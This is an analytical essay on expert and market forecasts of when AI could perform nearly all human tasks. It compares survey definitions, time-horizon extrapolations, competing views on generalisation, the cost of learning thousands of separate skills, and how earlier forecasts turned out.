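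The question is also about what a panel will agree on, which isn't quite the same as what AI will be able to do. An earlier question was worded in a similar way, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised its account of that question in *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected.

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 1,580 respondents had all published in leading AI journals or conferences in 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

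Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. This could make the forecast later than a fuller sample would give, since academics were more sceptical of explosive growth in AI than company researchers were in 25 interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

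Experts also disagree greatly with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts, which a single median year does not show, came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### How the definition moves the date

AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines will be able to do every task and others when machines could be built to do any occupation. The first group's forecast was 2042 and the second group's was 2098.

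Respondents put the date when machines can do every occupation 56 years after the date when they can do every task. This makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation too. Respondents may have pictured a short list of office tasks when asked about tasks, and surgeons and plumbers when asked about occupations. Whatever the reason, such a large gap between two descriptions of nearly the same thing means that neither date deserves much confidence. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the earlier date has received far wider coverage, and proposes combining the two.

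The occupation question requires only method generality, since a different machine could do each job. Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events, asks instead about a single system that can pass a set of tests. One is a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a person, and others require general robotic abilities. The median forecast was June 2033 in late 2025 and has since been as early as November 2030. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that uses the same criteria, has shown an expected date in 2036. Part of that gap may arise because an expected date is a mean, and a small chance of a very late arrival can make the mean years later.

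The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

| Forecast | Date of forecast | What AI must be able to do | Result |
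|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus | since late 2025 | pass a fixed set of tests as a single system | median as early as November 2030 |
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | beat strong professionals at 90% of non-physical tasks in every such occupation | median 2050, if before 2100 |
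| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | do any occupation better and more cheaply, with a machine built for it | 50% by 2098 |

Different definitions can't explain the whole range of forecast dates. The Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project both describe AI that does nearly all office work, but their dates are more than 20 years apart. That disagreement must come mostly from different expectations about progress.

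### From measured tasks to all tasks

Mertens and colleagues, who tested models on thousands of written job tasks, extrapolate the least from their data. They project that, if recent trends continue, leading models will complete most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard by 2030, with success rates of 88% to 97%. Models at the low end of that range would fail four times as often as those at the high end (12% versus 3% of the time).

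The projection covers only the 62.6% of O\*NET tasks that passed GPT-4's filter, so even 97% success would amount to about 61% of the whole list. A forecaster who extends the projection to "nearly any human task" needs a separate argument about physical and social work.

In July 2025, METR expected time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable tasks. Extending its trend to fields where AI could replace people for only seconds or minutes, it forecast that horizons there might grow to days or weeks within five years.

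If a model can do two-minute tasks in some field, its time horizon has to grow 1,200-fold, or double about ten times, before it can do a 40-hour week of work. At one doubling every four months, this would take a little over three years, but at the rate METR found for Tesla's driving software (0.6 doublings a year), it would take about 17. METR had hardly any data on fields with short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether those fields would catch up or stagnate. It notes that the date of full automation will depend on the last skills AI learns, which METR's benchmarks are least likely to include.

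The AI Futures Project instead assumes that AI will automate first programming and then AI research, and that the automated researchers will work out how to make AI do everything else. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described a simple method for dating the start of this process in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August. They estimate how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers, subtract one, and assume that the result doubles at regular intervals.

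Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that the present speed-up is 2, that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that the speed-up will be 20 when AI can replace the human programmers. The speed-up minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026. If the present speed-up is only 1.2, the top of the range METR measured in one study, it takes about 33 months. METR thought its range was probably too low.

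*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the group's full model doesn't track data separately but assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland thinks that including data would make the dates somewhat later, at least where generated data can't fully replace real data. This is a serious gap in forecasts about nearly all human tasks, because even a highly capable automated researcher would still need data from settings such as hospital bedsides.

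Some forecasters make this assumption openly. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He starts from METR's time horizons and adds that harder-to-measure abilities, such as situational awareness, subjectively seem to be improving about as fast. He may be right, but an impression is much weaker evidence than a time horizon. Alexander also expects a further delay before AI actually does half of those jobs, with an even chance that the delay lasts more than ten years.

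### Competing accounts of broad ability

These dates reflect different views about how AI systems acquire broad abilities. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, and said that another student who does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in his 2022 essay *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while driving systems need vastly more practice. He proposed building systems that learn how the world works mainly by observing it.

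Waymo's millions of miles of driving support the view that AI needs more data than people do to learn a task. But a teenager learning to drive has already spent years watching traffic and moving around, and Astra learned most levels of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people needed. Poor generalisation also matters less for tasks where data are easy to collect.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is much more optimistic. At Davos he predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Explaining his reasoning to Patel in February 2026, he said that early language models trained on narrow collections of text generalised poorly, and that broad ability appeared when developers trained on text from across the web. He expects reinforcement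 learning to follow the same pattern as developers move from mathematics and coding to many other tasks.

Amodei has a commercial interest in this view. The weak transfer from mathematics and coding to law and medicine doesn't refute it, though, because he expects transfer to come from training on a wide variety of tasks. A direct test would be to train copies of a model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, keeping the total amount of training the same, and compare their scores on tasks none of them had practised.

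In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could become comprehensive without any single system being general. Developers would build many specialised services, including some that help build new ones, and the breadth would belong to the whole collection and the process that extends it. His scenario needs only method generality, but it fits poorly with a job like a chief executive's, where much of the skill lies in deciding which problem needs attention.

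Steve Newman and Epoch AI discuss training one model on a huge number of tasks, which would keep that breadth in a single system.

Many researchers doubt that present methods are enough to reach AGI. Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 of them in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 52% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 66% thought it already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% hold both views, most likely because they expect the breakthrough soon. The sample is small, and the poll's definition of AGI, which requires a "wide range" of intellectual tasks, is less demanding than the Forecasting Research Institute's.

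### What thousands of separate skills would cost

The cost of training a model to do human work depends on whether skills are separate. Suppose human work consists of 6,000 skills, and a model needs $1 million of training data to learn each one. If the skills are separate, the data costs $6 billion in total.

Now suppose some of the data for each skill is general, so a developer can buy it once and use it for every skill. The rest is specific and has to be bought separately for each of the 6,000 skills.

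| General share of each skill's data | General data, bought once | Specific data for 6,000 skills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| 50% | $0.5 million | $3 billion | about $3 billion |
| 90% | $0.9 million | $600 million | about $601 million |
| 99% | $0.99 million | $60 million | about $61 million |

The saving could be far larger if the benefits from different skills added up. Suppose every dollar spent on one skill were worth 50 cents to each of the other 5,999. Spending about $333 on each skill would then give each one the equivalent of about $1 million, because 333 × (1 + 0.5 × 5,999) is about 1 million, and the total would be only $2 million. But a model would then have to learn surgery almost entirely from data on other jobs, and nothing in the transfer experiments suggests that it could.

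Even $6 billion is well under half of what Waymo raised in February 2026, so if these numbers are right, developers could afford to cover nearly everything without any transfer. But the numbers may be far too low for some skills. If just 60 of the 6,000 skills cost $1 billion each, as a skill like driving easily could, they would add about $60 billion.

Time may limit developers more than money does. If suppliers can prepare data for 1,000 separate skills a year, the work takes six years, and halving the data needed for each skill cuts that to about three. But a skill whose results take five years to appear would still take at least five years, however much a developer spends.

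If skills are separate, AI will acquire them over a long period, starting with those that are most valuable and easiest to record, and it might do 90% of tasks decades before it does all of them. That gap should be much shorter if one shared ability drives performance on most tasks. Experts may disagree in the surveys partly because they are picturing different points in this progression.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

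Experts have often expected AI to reach specific test results later than it did. Hadshar describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters took part over four months. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and subject experts gave it 8.6%, but AI reached that standard in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

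The institute's 2026 panel predicted that, by the end of the year, the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people about 3.4 hours. METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

Forecasting is another example. The statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an analysis by the institute in July 2026 suggested AI had already matched superforecasters.

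The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. The Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, came in November 2026, though the Clay Institute had not yet decided whether to award the prize.

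Some predictions of broad ability have been too optimistic. Gizmodo reports that Elon Musk expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. In October 2025, the best system could complete 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecast fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In August 2026 the group judged that progress was at 70% to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. By November, using METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, it judged that speed-up to be five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive of its August forecasts had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. Revisions of this size are a good reason not to rely heavily on the group's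 latest date, though it deserves credit for publishing its misses.

The forecasts that proved too slow are a reason to expect the next benchmark results sooner than the median expert does. They are a weaker reason to expect AI to do nearly all human tasks earlier, because they covered mathematics, software and forecasting questions, which have checkable answers. Forecasts of how many AI-completed freelance projects clients will accept, or how often robots will finish chores in unfamiliar homes, would better test whether experts also underestimate how broadly AI capabilities generalise.
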